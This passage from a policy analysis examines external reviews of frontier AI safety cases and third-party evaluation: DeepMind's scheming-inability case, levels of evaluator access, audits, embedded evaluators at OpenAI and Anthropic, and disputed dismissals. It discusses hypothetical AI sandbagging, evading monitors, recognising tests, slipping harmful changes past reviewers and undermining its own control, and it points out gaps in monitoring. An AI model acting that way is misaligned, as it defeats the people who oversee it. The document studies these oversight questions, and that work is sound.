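If both are true, the model cannot cause severe harm even if it is misaligned. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) examined whether the argument could support a decision to deploy the model. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months. They had limited contact with the developer. A Google DeepMind researcher clarified the main claim before they started, and the company could comment on a draft near the end. The published review includes no reply from the company.

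The reviewers first read the safety case separately and wrote down their doubts, to avoid simply adopting each other's opinions. They then used Assurance 2.0, a safety engineering method in which reviewers trace each claim to its supporting argument and evidence and list "defeaters", or reasons to doubt a step. They worked out for themselves how the model might cause harm and compared this with the developer's account. Finally, they wrote counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the original conclusion is unjustified.

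One of the reviewers' main findings was that Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". The company had said in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that society should decide the threshold. The reviewers answered that until society agrees on one, a developer has to specify the scale of harm its claim covers. They defined severe harm as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

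The reviewers also found that the safety case did not properly describe the system it covered. It applied to "internal deployment", which might mean use by Google DeepMind's researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It also did not specify whether "the model" included tools, long-term memory and filters. The reviewers wrote their own description with eleven components, including the people who approve the model's work, the software that runs its commands and the monitors that watch it. By their account, Google DeepMind tested only one of the eleven, the language model itself.

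This omission affects the conclusion. A model that cannot work out where it is running may not need to if its instructions describe the company's network. A model that is poor at hiding its actions may still get a harmful change through if it produces more code than people can read.

### Counter-examples to the first premise

Google DeepMind based its first premise on a comparison with employees. It argued that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at concealment, and that the same is true of a model under similar oversight. The safety case cited "threat modelling and examples" as evidence for this, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting it.

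They offered two counter-examples in which nobody at the company needed stealth to cause the damage. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the British economy alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and lost over $460 million.

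Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike outage met the threshold, but it was an accident. It refutes the broad claim that the model "could not cause severe harm", because a model can also make a disastrous mistake. It is weaker evidence about scheming, because a saboteur has to get a particular harmful change past colleagues, whereas an accident can happen if they miss any one bad change among thousands. The reviewers mention the Société Générale case only in passing, but it fits the premise better, because a trader at the French bank deliberately hid positions that cost it billions of euros. Google DeepMind could reply that he was unusually good at concealment, but nobody can settle that without a definition of "top human-level stealth".

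The reviewers also objected to the second premise, which required the developer to show only that the model lacked either stealth or situational awareness. They wanted the developer to show that it lacked both. Suppose evaluators are 90% sure that the model lacks stealth and 90% sure that it lacks situational awareness. If these doubts are independent, they can be 99% sure that it lacks at least one. But a model that sandbagged, meaning that it failed on purpose, could invalidate both sets of tests. If there is a 5% chance of that, and the results are uninformative when it happens, the figure drops to about 94%. Google DeepMind had listed sandbagging as a limitation but gave no argument for ruling it out.

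### Eleven tests that amounted to three

Eleven tests assessed Gemini's situational awareness. In nine, the model had to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. Another involved repairing a broken tool, and the last involved getting information from log files. The reviewers therefore counted the eleven as about three distinct tests.

Suppose a model without situational awareness is twice as likely to fail any one of these tests as a model that has it. Eleven independent failures would multiply the odds that the model lacks the ability by 2¹¹, or 2,048. If the nine similar tests count as one, there are only three independent failures, which would multiply the odds by eight. The nine tests do provide more evidence than a single test, because a model might fail one of them by bad luck, but they can't show what it would do in a different kind of situation.

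A model might also fail all nine tests because it lacks persistence or skill with tools, even if it understands its circumstances well. Most of the tests covered a single session, so they would miss a model that learned about its surroundings gradually and kept notes.

Google DeepMind had five tests of stealth. The reviewers considered two informative: in one, the model had to cover its tracks, and in the other, it had to get forbidden content past a monitor. They thought a third revealed little, because a model could fail it through poor planning. The last two counted slightly against the company's claim. In one of these, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time, although this may show persuasiveness more than stealth.

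The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did not reliably show these abilities in the tests, and weak support for the claim that it would lack them in real use. They did not publish numerical odds because the inputs would have been subjective and the tests overlapped. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found that the exercise helped their own thinking but that its outputs were of little direct use.

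### How much the review shows

The criticism is most serious if Google DeepMind relied on the safety case when it deployed the model, and the reviewers could not tell whether it had. The company's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, but the company's safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. Gaps that are normal in a research paper would be alarming in the main justification for a deployment. The reviewers judged the safety case as a justification for deployment. One of their first recommendations is that developers state which decision a safety case supports.

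No developer can currently meet some of the reviewers' demands. The reviewers note that safety-critical industries typically require failure probabilities of around one in a billion, and that no known method can establish this by testing a system only from the outside. By the formula for clean results, showing a rate that low would take about three billion independent runs without a failure. This is a good argument against relying on tests alone, but it applies to every AI company, and the reviewers acknowledge that the gaps reflect the state of the field.

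The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counteract the developer's bias towards its own conclusion, so readers should allow for the opposite bias in the review. The reviewers credit Assurance 2.0 with helping them find the problems, but they report that many were already evident in their first notes, especially in the notes of the more experienced members. Two or three experienced people might therefore find many of the problems in a week. The reviewers had also read about the method before they took those notes, so it is hard to tell how much it contributed.

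The safety case first appeared in May 2025 and covered the model's immediate successors for about four months. The review came out in April 2026, too late to influence the decision about Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it could improve the next safety case.

The reviewers found Google DeepMind's argument clearer than most public justifications for releasing a model. They praised the company for making the tests open-source and thanked it for publishing the safety case, which made their review possible. They worried that criticism might discourage other companies from publishing. Readers who compare companies should count a missing safety case as worse than a flawed one, because otherwise the most open developers could end up with the worst reputations.

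One recommendation is that a developer's safety case specify the version of the model, how people will use it, the weakest parts of the argument, and what would overturn the conclusion or make it expire. The company should sign the case instead of named employees, because the company takes responsibility for the release and people find it easier to criticise an organisation than a colleague. Reviewers should list the possible routes to harm before they read the developer's list.

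### Closer contact with the developer

The reviewers name METR's work on Anthropic's risk reports as the closest precedent. METR published reviews of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk in October 2025 and of its sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. In both, as in the Google DeepMind case, outsiders assessed a developer's own account of its risks. The main difference Barrett and colleagues note is that they had little engagement with the developer.

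With more contact, the reviewers could have asked what "internal deployment" meant instead of spending weeks reconstructing it. They could also have rejected the case early and requested the missing documents before looking at the evidence. METR returned to the same subject within about five months, so readers of its two reviews can check whether Anthropic dealt with the earlier criticisms, which they can't do with a single review of one document.

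Closer contact with the developer also makes it harder for readers to know what the reviewers contributed. If a developer corrects its report after a private conversation, the published version looks better and the reviewers appear to have found less. Reviewers can solve this by publishing a list of their main objections and what the developer did about each. Barrett and colleagues favour this kind of back-and-forth, but their four person-months were enough for only one round, and they do not settle how several rounds could fit into a commercial release schedule.

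### How much access outsiders get

The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define the term. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of access, which they believe match the different standards the Code mentions.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable | Matching term in the Code |
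|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: evaluators send prompts and read the outputs | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low risk | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box: they also see some internals, such as the probability of each possible next word | Substantial | A significant jump in capability | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box: they can see all the internals and train the model further | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a release that depends on the results | "More innovative" |

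Deeper access can help evaluators avoid missing a model's abilities or reporting dangers that are not there. Training the model further may uncover an ability that prompts alone did not reveal, and more time and information allow evaluators to rerun doubtful tests. Apollo Research (2026) argues that white-box access has become necessary because models can recognise tests. Evaluators who can see a model's internal activity may detect this recognition even if its output never mentions it.

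The main drawback of giving outside evaluators more access is the security risk. An evaluator who sees word probabilities may be able to work out the size of a secret model, and one who works for several developers may carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks as other industries do, with temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and interfaces that let evaluators use the model without getting a copy of it. Some newer privacy tools are still too slow or cumbersome for routine use on large models.

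The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive only the minimum information necessary. This is sensible for the model's weights, which reviewers of an argument rarely need. But the developer usually decides what is necessary, and has to do so before the review begins. Google DeepMind may well have thought that a description of its internal deployment was unnecessary, but the missing description turned out to be one of the biggest gaps.

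Charnock and colleagues treat time as a separate aspect of access. Evaluators may get no time with a model before release, or more than 20 working days. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team with black-box access for two months might learn more than a team with white-box access for four days. Evaluators should therefore report how much time they had as well as their level of access.

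### Auditing the whole organisation

Outside reviewers would leave some risks unexamined even if they had unlimited time with a finished model. Apollo Research points out that severe failures can happen inside a company long before release, and that many depend on procedures, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use of a model. The attack on Hugging Face began during development, so testing the final version could not have prevented it.

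*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors examine the whole company. They would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. An auditor might find that a model passed every test but that hundreds of employees could copy its weights.

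Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which express how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve:

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and speak mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all developers of frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** gives auditors more non-public information. They depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the organisation. It is the near-term goal for the most advanced companies.
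- **AAL-3** would have auditors take fewer assumptions for granted and examine more of the company's systems and processes. It is not yet feasible.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out any deception by the company that was large enough to matter. This is not feasible yet either.

An audit at either of the levels now available could therefore miss a determined deception, but it still has value. Financial auditors also miss some frauds, but companies find it harder to deceive investors when they have to show experts their records. An AI audit should state its level prominently, because many readers will assume that any audit rules out lying.

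Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them changes. If auditors approve a company's monitoring in March and the company gives its agents internet access in April, the March finding should no longer count.

### Whether access produces evidence

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outsiders much deeper access, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make the results useful. It rightly distinguishes access from evidence. Charnock and colleagues' levels describe what evaluators can see, while the AALs describe how far others can trust the conclusions. An evaluator who reran the nine configuration-file tests with white-box access would still learn about only one kind of situation.

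An evaluator's right to choose which records to review can matter more than the number of records. Suppose an embedded evaluator reads 10,000 records that the developer picked from an agent's work, and finds no misconduct. This sets no limit on how often the agent misbehaves, since the developer may have left out the bad records. If the evaluator instead draws 300 records at random from the complete log and finds no misconduct, the rate is probably below 1%, provided that a careful reader would recognise misconduct in the records.

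More access can make an evaluator's conclusions less precise. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that each step from a model to a complete system to a group of interacting agents adds sources of variation to the results. Studying the whole company is more relevant than testing a model, but the company is harder to measure.

Barrett and colleagues had very little access and still found serious problems, but nearly all of these were gaps in an argument. They could not establish whether Gemini had sandbagged or whether Google's oversight worked in practice. Outside reviewers need access to answer questions like these, and a developer that refuses it cannot fairly complain that they have no evidence. A company that announces new access should also publish what the evaluators plan to find out, how they will choose their samples, and what result would count against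 the company.

### When the tests cannot be repeated

Outsiders often can't repeat a test, because the questions are too dangerous to share or the developer has withdrawn that version of the model. A reviewer might receive the official's plan and report, but not the copied networks or the AI system.

An outside reviewer can check that two successes in 61 runs give an upper limit just below 10% on the success rate, and that the conclusion stays within the scope of the plan. But she can't detect a fault that the documents don't show, such as a program that recorded wiped servers as intact. The Frontier Model Forum notes that documents describe how a developer intended its protections to work, which may differ from how they work under pressure.

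Her approval should therefore mean only that, if the report is accurate, the system probably succeeds at this attack less than 10% of the time. Rejecting the argument would not show that the system is dangerous. Barrett and colleagues are careful to present their counter-cases as reasons why Google DeepMind's conclusion was unjustified, without predicting that Gemini would cause severe harm.

The reviewer can make her conclusion less conditional by asking for the full logs of all 61 runs and scoring them herself. A sample would not be enough, because one more success would have meant refusal. If the official's staff had wrongly scored a single run as a failure, a random sample of 20 logs would have only a one-in-three chance of including it. If the official withholds the logs, her review should state that she did not check the scores, because many readers will otherwise assume that she did.

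## Who should choose the tests

Even a reviewer who scores all 61 logs herself checks only the tests that the official chose. Choosing tests, running them and acting on the results are separate jobs. In Britain, for example, the government decides what a car's annual inspection covers, a private garage inspects the car, and the police can stop someone who drives it after it has failed. AI developers have often done all three jobs themselves. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports a complaint by Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

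A bad choice of tests is harder to detect than a badly run test. When the developer runs tests that the official chose, a reviewer can find mistakes in the logs. The logs are less useful when the developer chooses the tests, because the official can run them all correctly even if none of them covers the harm that matters.

In practice, the jobs of designing tests, running them and interpreting the results overlap. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, point out that people often need to know in detail how a test was built to interpret its results. Designers also have to tune some tests to a particular model, so they need about as much access to the model as the people who run those tests.

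### Four candidates

Developers know their models best. They have a model for months before anyone else does, and can replace a test as soon as it proves too easy. They also hold records nobody else has, such as the 1.3 million conversations OpenAI used for its replays. But a developer makes money if the model passes. Even honest staff tend to test for faults they have already thought of, and OpenAI gives protection against "self-confirmation" as one reason for using outside assessors. Hiring outsiders only partly solves this if the developer also writes their brief. In September 2026, OpenAI published the four areas it wanted assessors to test, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

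Governments have a stronger claim than companies to choose the tests because they have a public mandate and some of their staff can read classified material. Thurnherr and colleagues cite a study of auditing in nine other fields, where public bodies tended to be more involved when the risks were high and the information sensitive. Much of the work on biological risk needs no security clearance, however, which weakens the argument from secrecy. Governments can also be slow to build up skills in a new field and cautious with taxpayers' money. If one institute writes all the tests, a single budget cut can end them. A government that wants its own AI industry to outcompete others may also prefer less thorough tests.

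A government can run tests without choosing them all, as NIST does in its newest testing programme, Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes the programme, which opened in July 2026. Researchers and other experts can contribute datasets and tasks, and in return NIST reports how leading models perform on them. Developers can submit models but never see the data. The first subjects are quantum science, genomics and video for public safety, so AITE tests usefulness more than danger. Taking part is voluntary, and nobody has to act on a bad score. NIST warns that results on so few datasets may not predict performance elsewhere, and that publishing them does not amount to government approval.

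Independent evaluators have no product to sell, so they lose nothing directly when a model fails. They can also ask competing companies the same questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that did this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. However, an evaluator that needs developers' continued cooperation has a reason to keep them happy. Evaluators also choose tests they know how to build, so a group of biologists will probably find more biological risks than financial ones, even if it is independent.

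People who live with a system's mistakes often know about harms that everyone else has overlooked. The National Fair Housing Alliance, for example, thought to test whether language models steer house-hunters to different neighborhoods by race. But no single group speaks for everyone affected, so somebody has to decide which groups to invite. Many of these groups have little experience of measurement, and they are badly placed to spot a danger that has not yet hurt anyone, such as a model that hides its aims.

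These objections are good reasons not to let any one candidate choose all the tests. The official could decide which harms the suite must cover and what result would stop the sale, since the official has to answer for the decision. Plant technicians could propose additions and get a written reply to each. The developer could write some of the tests, because it knows how to get the best performance out of its system. An outside security firm could write others that the developer never sees.

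### Matching the test to the designer

In a memo published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Thurnherr and colleagues propose a more systematic way to divide the work, starting with four approaches.

| Who writes the tests | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| A government AI institute | Security, independence, access to classified information | Expensive, and does little to build up other evaluators |
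| An institute together with hired experts | Specialist knowledge, easier oversight, access to classified information | Expensive, and takes coordination |
| Third parties with grants from an institute or AI companies | Several teams can repeat each other's work and try unusual methods | Less quality control and public accountability |
| The developer | Expertise, low cost | Conflict of interest, and less oversight |

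Thurnherr and colleagues say there are nine criteria for choosing between them, but they number only eight, four about the risk and four about the method. Their worked examples also consider how uncertain the risk is and how standardised the method is.

The official would first exclude anyone who lacks the skills, clearance, model access or money to write the test. The official would then ask which remaining candidates could produce a working test fastest, and which are independent enough given how serious the harm would be. If a candidate's interests differ from the public's, the official would also ask whether a public body could tell that a test did not work, and how long that would take.

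The table below applies the eight criteria to two tests. The first, one of the memo's examples, measures whether a model helps novices make a biological weapon by explaining public information. The second is NFHA's steering test. The memo has no example on discrimination, so the entries for this test extend the memo's method.

| Criterion | Help for novices with a weapon | Steering house-hunters by race |
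|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Biosecurity, which few people know well | Housing law and local neighbourhoods |
| Sensitive information | Probably nothing classified | None |
| Urgency | For the decision-maker to judge | High if buyers already use the model |
| Incentive to prevent the harm | Weak for a company, because most victims would be outsiders | Weak for a company, because buyers may never notice |
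| Access to the model | Little, unless the developer will publish the weights | Ordinary use of the product |
| Cost of designing the test | Fairly low | Low |
| Skill with the method | Trials with human volunteers | Pairs of requests that differ only in the buyer's race |
| Ease of checking the test | Moderate | High, because anyone can repeat the pairs |

For the weapons test, Thurnherr and colleagues conclude that public bodies should fund several third parties to write it, and perhaps also require developers to write tests that others can verify. If the test involves getting detailed instructions for an advanced weapon out of a model whose inner workings the evaluators can see, they would have a government institute write it instead, because the work may require classified information and extensive access.

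The criteria favour having a fair-housing group with a public grant design the steering test, because it has the relevant knowledge and needs no special access. The developer could then run the group's test on every new version, since an outsider would quickly notice if the developer ran it badly.

The memo's assumption about cost needs correcting. A small charity could design a trial with volunteers but probably couldn't run it alone. Thurnherr and colleagues expect such a trial to be fairly cheap to develop, since it needs no long technical process, but running one is harder. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues scheduled almost 24,000 hours of volunteers' time and was still too small. It also relied on versions of models without safety classifiers, and ordinary customers can't get those versions.

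The scheme also starts too late to settle the most important choice, which is what to test for. It helps the official find someone to write a test of racial steering only after somebody has suggested that steering deserves one. Thurnherr and colleagues would have public bodies publish guidance on which evaluations they expect, but they warn that if the guidance is too confident, evaluators may stop looking for risks it does not mention. A government that follows their advice should therefore reserve some grants for tests that nobody in government asked for.

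### What makes an evaluator independent

An evaluator can be independent in some ways and not in others. For example, a charity might have no outside owner, take no fee and write its own report, while the developer decides which questions it may study. The charity would reach its own conclusions, but the developer could restrict them to harmless topics.

Ownership is the easiest part to check. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A team with no obvious owner can still fall short of this standard, for example if a member used to work for the developer and still has shares in it.

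Evaluators depend on AI companies for support to different degrees. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of its assessments and takes no money from others. It discloses which arrangement it used and refuses any funding that depends on the results. METR is funded by donations, but the free tokens it gets from AI companies also support its own research and engineering, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A company that withdrew them would therefore disrupt more than one assessment.

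The questions an evaluator asks determine what it can discover. A developer can restrict those questions directly, by agreeing on a narrow scope, or indirectly, by showing only some of its own records.

An evaluator can have **editorial control**, meaning that it decides what its report concludes, without having full **freedom to publish** the report. METR was in this position when it studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models. It reported that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed within a year, but Anthropic's redactions limited how much detail it could give about the estimate.

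Readers can cope with redactions better if the evaluator says whether the removed material was important. METR states in its report on its pilot with four companies that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. Without such a statement, readers can't tell whether a redaction hides a finding or only a minor detail such as a server name.

Evaluators have tried to turn these ideas into common rules. SecureBio helped write AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and groups its own commitments under five of the standard's aims: enough access and resources, few conflicts of interest, autonomy in analysis, transparent methods and results, and protection for sensitive information.

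SecureBio asks for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training, and says in its public report if its access was inadequate. Developers see the report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove a result for making them look bad. SecureBio also withholds details that could help someone make a weapon.

Some of SecureBio's practices go beyond the standard. It keeps a private set of tasks and regularly compares models' scores on them with their scores on the tasks it shares. It gives companies only summary scores, so they can't train a model to pass particular tasks. When it can, it publishes its own report alongside the developer's, which makes it harder for a company to quote a reassuring sentence and leave out the rest. This is SecureBio's account of its own conduct, but readers can check much of it against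 the reports.

### Embedding evaluators inside a company

In September 2026, after several AI companies called for evaluators to work inside their offices, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. Some signatories run or work for organisations that could get embedded evaluation work, such as Transluce, a non-profit research lab. They therefore have an interest in companies embedding more evaluators, although most of the conditions would also bind them.

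Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* later set out the terms of a six-week pilot at OpenAI, due to start in early December. The terms are detailed enough to compare the pilot with the letter.

| What the letter asks for | What Transluce has |
|---|---|
| No ownership by AI companies, no other significant business with them, no payment that depends on findings, and full editorial control | No payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides workspace; control over its own report |
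| Several evaluators with different expertise, free to report how their conclusions differ | A place among four organisations |
| Public methods and terms, unfiltered contact with the board, and only temporary redactions to protect a few interests | Published terms; a board committee that receives the full report; no right to publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | No fee for OpenAI to withdraw, but a planned second assessment whose details are not final |
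| Access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees | A handful of models and selected tests, which Transluce calls "not comparable" to employee-level access |

The ban on publishing results about internal models could seriously distort the public report. If an unreleased model deceives people in Transluce's tests and the released models do not, the public will read only about the released ones. Transluce may state that the restrictions affected its conclusions, and it can give the board committee its full findings. It will also list the access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and readers should look at that list first.

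Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months at OpenAI, according to the organisation's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to undermine the alignment or control of themselves or their successors during training, evaluations and internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour.

The terms treat conversations with employees differently from documents. Under the terms, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't verify it from the logs, Apollo can report only that the company declined to confirm a statement, and how this limits Apollo's conclusions.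 The rule helps keep rumours out of Apollo's reports but gives OpenAI some control over whether embarrassing facts are published.

The other two assignments at OpenAI also have limits. METR will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire's role is closer to a consultant's than an inspector's. It studies the internal workings of models and will help monitor and debug training. ITPro reports that Goodfire's "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish its findings.

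Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI must approve some of the assessors' staff and chooses which employees they may speak to. It also notes that METR's assessment is narrower in scope than the one METR proposed in October. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support these points. Vetting staff for security is reasonable, but OpenAI could also use its veto to keep out its critics, so evaluators should publish how many people OpenAI rejects and why.

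Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that embedded evaluations have no standards yet. The last point is true of binding standards, but OpenAI had the September letter to work from, and Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its pilot.

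Anthropic's arrangement with METR started earlier and appears broader. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), though Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. The company also uses SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic, so it would probably fail the letter's condition about other commercial ties. As of December 2026, Google and Meta do not appear to have announced embedded evaluators.

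### The dismissals at OpenAI

An embedded evaluator learns a great deal from employees who know where to look, and a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of what happens to those employees. Around the start of October 2026, the company dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. Both sides agree that the company dismissed them but disagree about why.

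Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face. In a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

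Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for work, and the IT department had failed to revoke that access when she no longer needed it.

OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for speaking up. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes its statement that the three fired employees "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company added that they had done so more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". METR declined to comment.

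The public evidence does not show which account is right. OpenAI has not published details that outsiders could check, and the former employees can describe only what OpenAI told them. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company may enforce a real rule more strictly against people who annoy it. An investigator could test this by checking how OpenAI treated other employees who broke the same rules.

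Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI gave METR a new assignment in November, but Korbak saw the limited terms of the new programme as a quiet retreat from Altman's promise of "employee-like access".

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. The September letter would not fully prevent this. Its signatories ask companies to allow candid one-on-one conversations, but they demand protection from retaliation for evaluators, not for the staff who talk to them. A clear written rule about what employees may share would help both sides, because employees would know what they could say and companies could show which part of the rule someone had broken.

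### A common fund for evaluators

Evaluators who take no money from developers need another source of funding. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. A company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the spending levels the paper gives, $19 billion to $100 billion, that is about $10 million to $50 million per company, roughly what a large American company pays its financial auditors.

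The collapse of the energy company Enron in the early 2000s is a warning against letting AI companies hire their own assessors. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions from consulting for the company and ignored signs of fraud. If a common fund pays for assessments, an assessor who gives one company a bad report can still get more work, because that company does not decide who is hired.

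Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent non-profit run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The non-profit would set entry requirements for assessors and approve methods, so it would also influence the choice of tests. Assessors would move to another company after a set period and have a protected way to report interference.

The plan would address payment much better than the other parts of independence. Companies could still decide what an assessor sees and ask for redactions. They could also jointly cut their contributions if they disliked the results, unless a law required them to pay. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum start the fund, but its members are the companies under assessment, so outsiders would need a majority on the board that chooses the assessors.

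Free access is also harder to replace than fees. The fund could buy METR's tokens for released models at the normal price, but unreleased models have no price, and only the developer can provide them. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that a government institute could negotiate access on evaluators' behalf. The institute would then also see whether the contracts covered the right risks. Together, the fund and the institute would remove the developer's control over money and weaken its control over access.

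### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

A well-chosen test by an independent evaluator has an effect only if someone responds to the result. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for evidence of such responses. Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler collected 449 reports by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about leading models.

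The four researchers classified 211 of these as unfavourable findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety policies. Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response, such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access restriction, that the company had publicly documented and explicitly attributed to the finding.

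Companies may have acted on some of the findings in that 86%. The study counts no response if a developer reads a report and adds a filter without telling anyone, or announces the filter without crediting the evaluator. Companies have some reason to stay quiet, because describing a fix can draw attention to the weakness and to any older models that still have it. Deciding what counts as "proportionate" also takes judgement. Casper signed the September letter and has long argued for stronger outside scrutiny, so it would be useful for someone with different views to reclassify a sample of the findings.

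The figure is much better evidence that outsiders can't tell whether companies respond. This is a serious problem in itself, because an evaluator who doesn't know whether a developer has fixed a fault can't decide whether to test for it again or move on. A developer could largely solve this by publishing a short reply to each significant finding, saying what it changed or why it changed nothing. If publishing the details would be dangerous, the evaluator could confirm the fix without describing it.

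Casper and his colleagues also documented effects on public policy for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action. They recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, repairing faults and checking the repairs, modelled on those in fields such as food, medicines and transport.

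## Who is held to account for testing

Casper and his colleagues recommend formal procedures, but such procedures work only if someone has the power to require them. Lawmakers in Europe and several American states have begun to create such powers. The new rules mostly allow penalties for developers that ignore their own safety plans, hide results or lie about them. It is much less clear what happens to developers that run the wrong tests.

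Suppose a developer wants to show that its new model cannot help with cyber attacks, but tests it only on the maze puzzle from the CSAW hacking competition. The model fails the puzzle, and the developer reports this truthfully and releases the model. The table shows who would be involved under each of the main laws.

| Law | Who must test | Who chooses the tests | Who checks | What can follow a failure |
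|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Companies that provide the most advanced models | The company, which should normally match the state of the art | Outside evaluators, with exemptions, and the European AI Office | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, or withdrawal of the model |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers, under their own safety frameworks | The developer | An outside auditor, every year from 2028 | A penalty of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
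| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, under their own safety frameworks | The developer, subject to any rules the state adopts | The state's Department of Financial Services | Penalties similar to those in Illinois |
| California's SB 813 | Nobody | A state-approved verification body, if a company hires one | A state agency | The body loses its approval |
| California's AB 1405 | Nobody | The auditor, following recognised standards where they exist | The same agency, from 2029 | The auditor loses its registration, and the agency may refer the case for prosecution or other enforcement |

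### The European Union

Article 55 of the AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most advanced models to find and reduce systemic risks, which are risks that could be large enough to affect the whole European market. The Article does not list the tests, but the Code of Practice is more specific. Signing the Code is voluntary, but according to CSET, companies have a strong incentive to sign because regulators will assume that a company that follows the Code also complies with the Act. Other companies have to prove their compliance another way.

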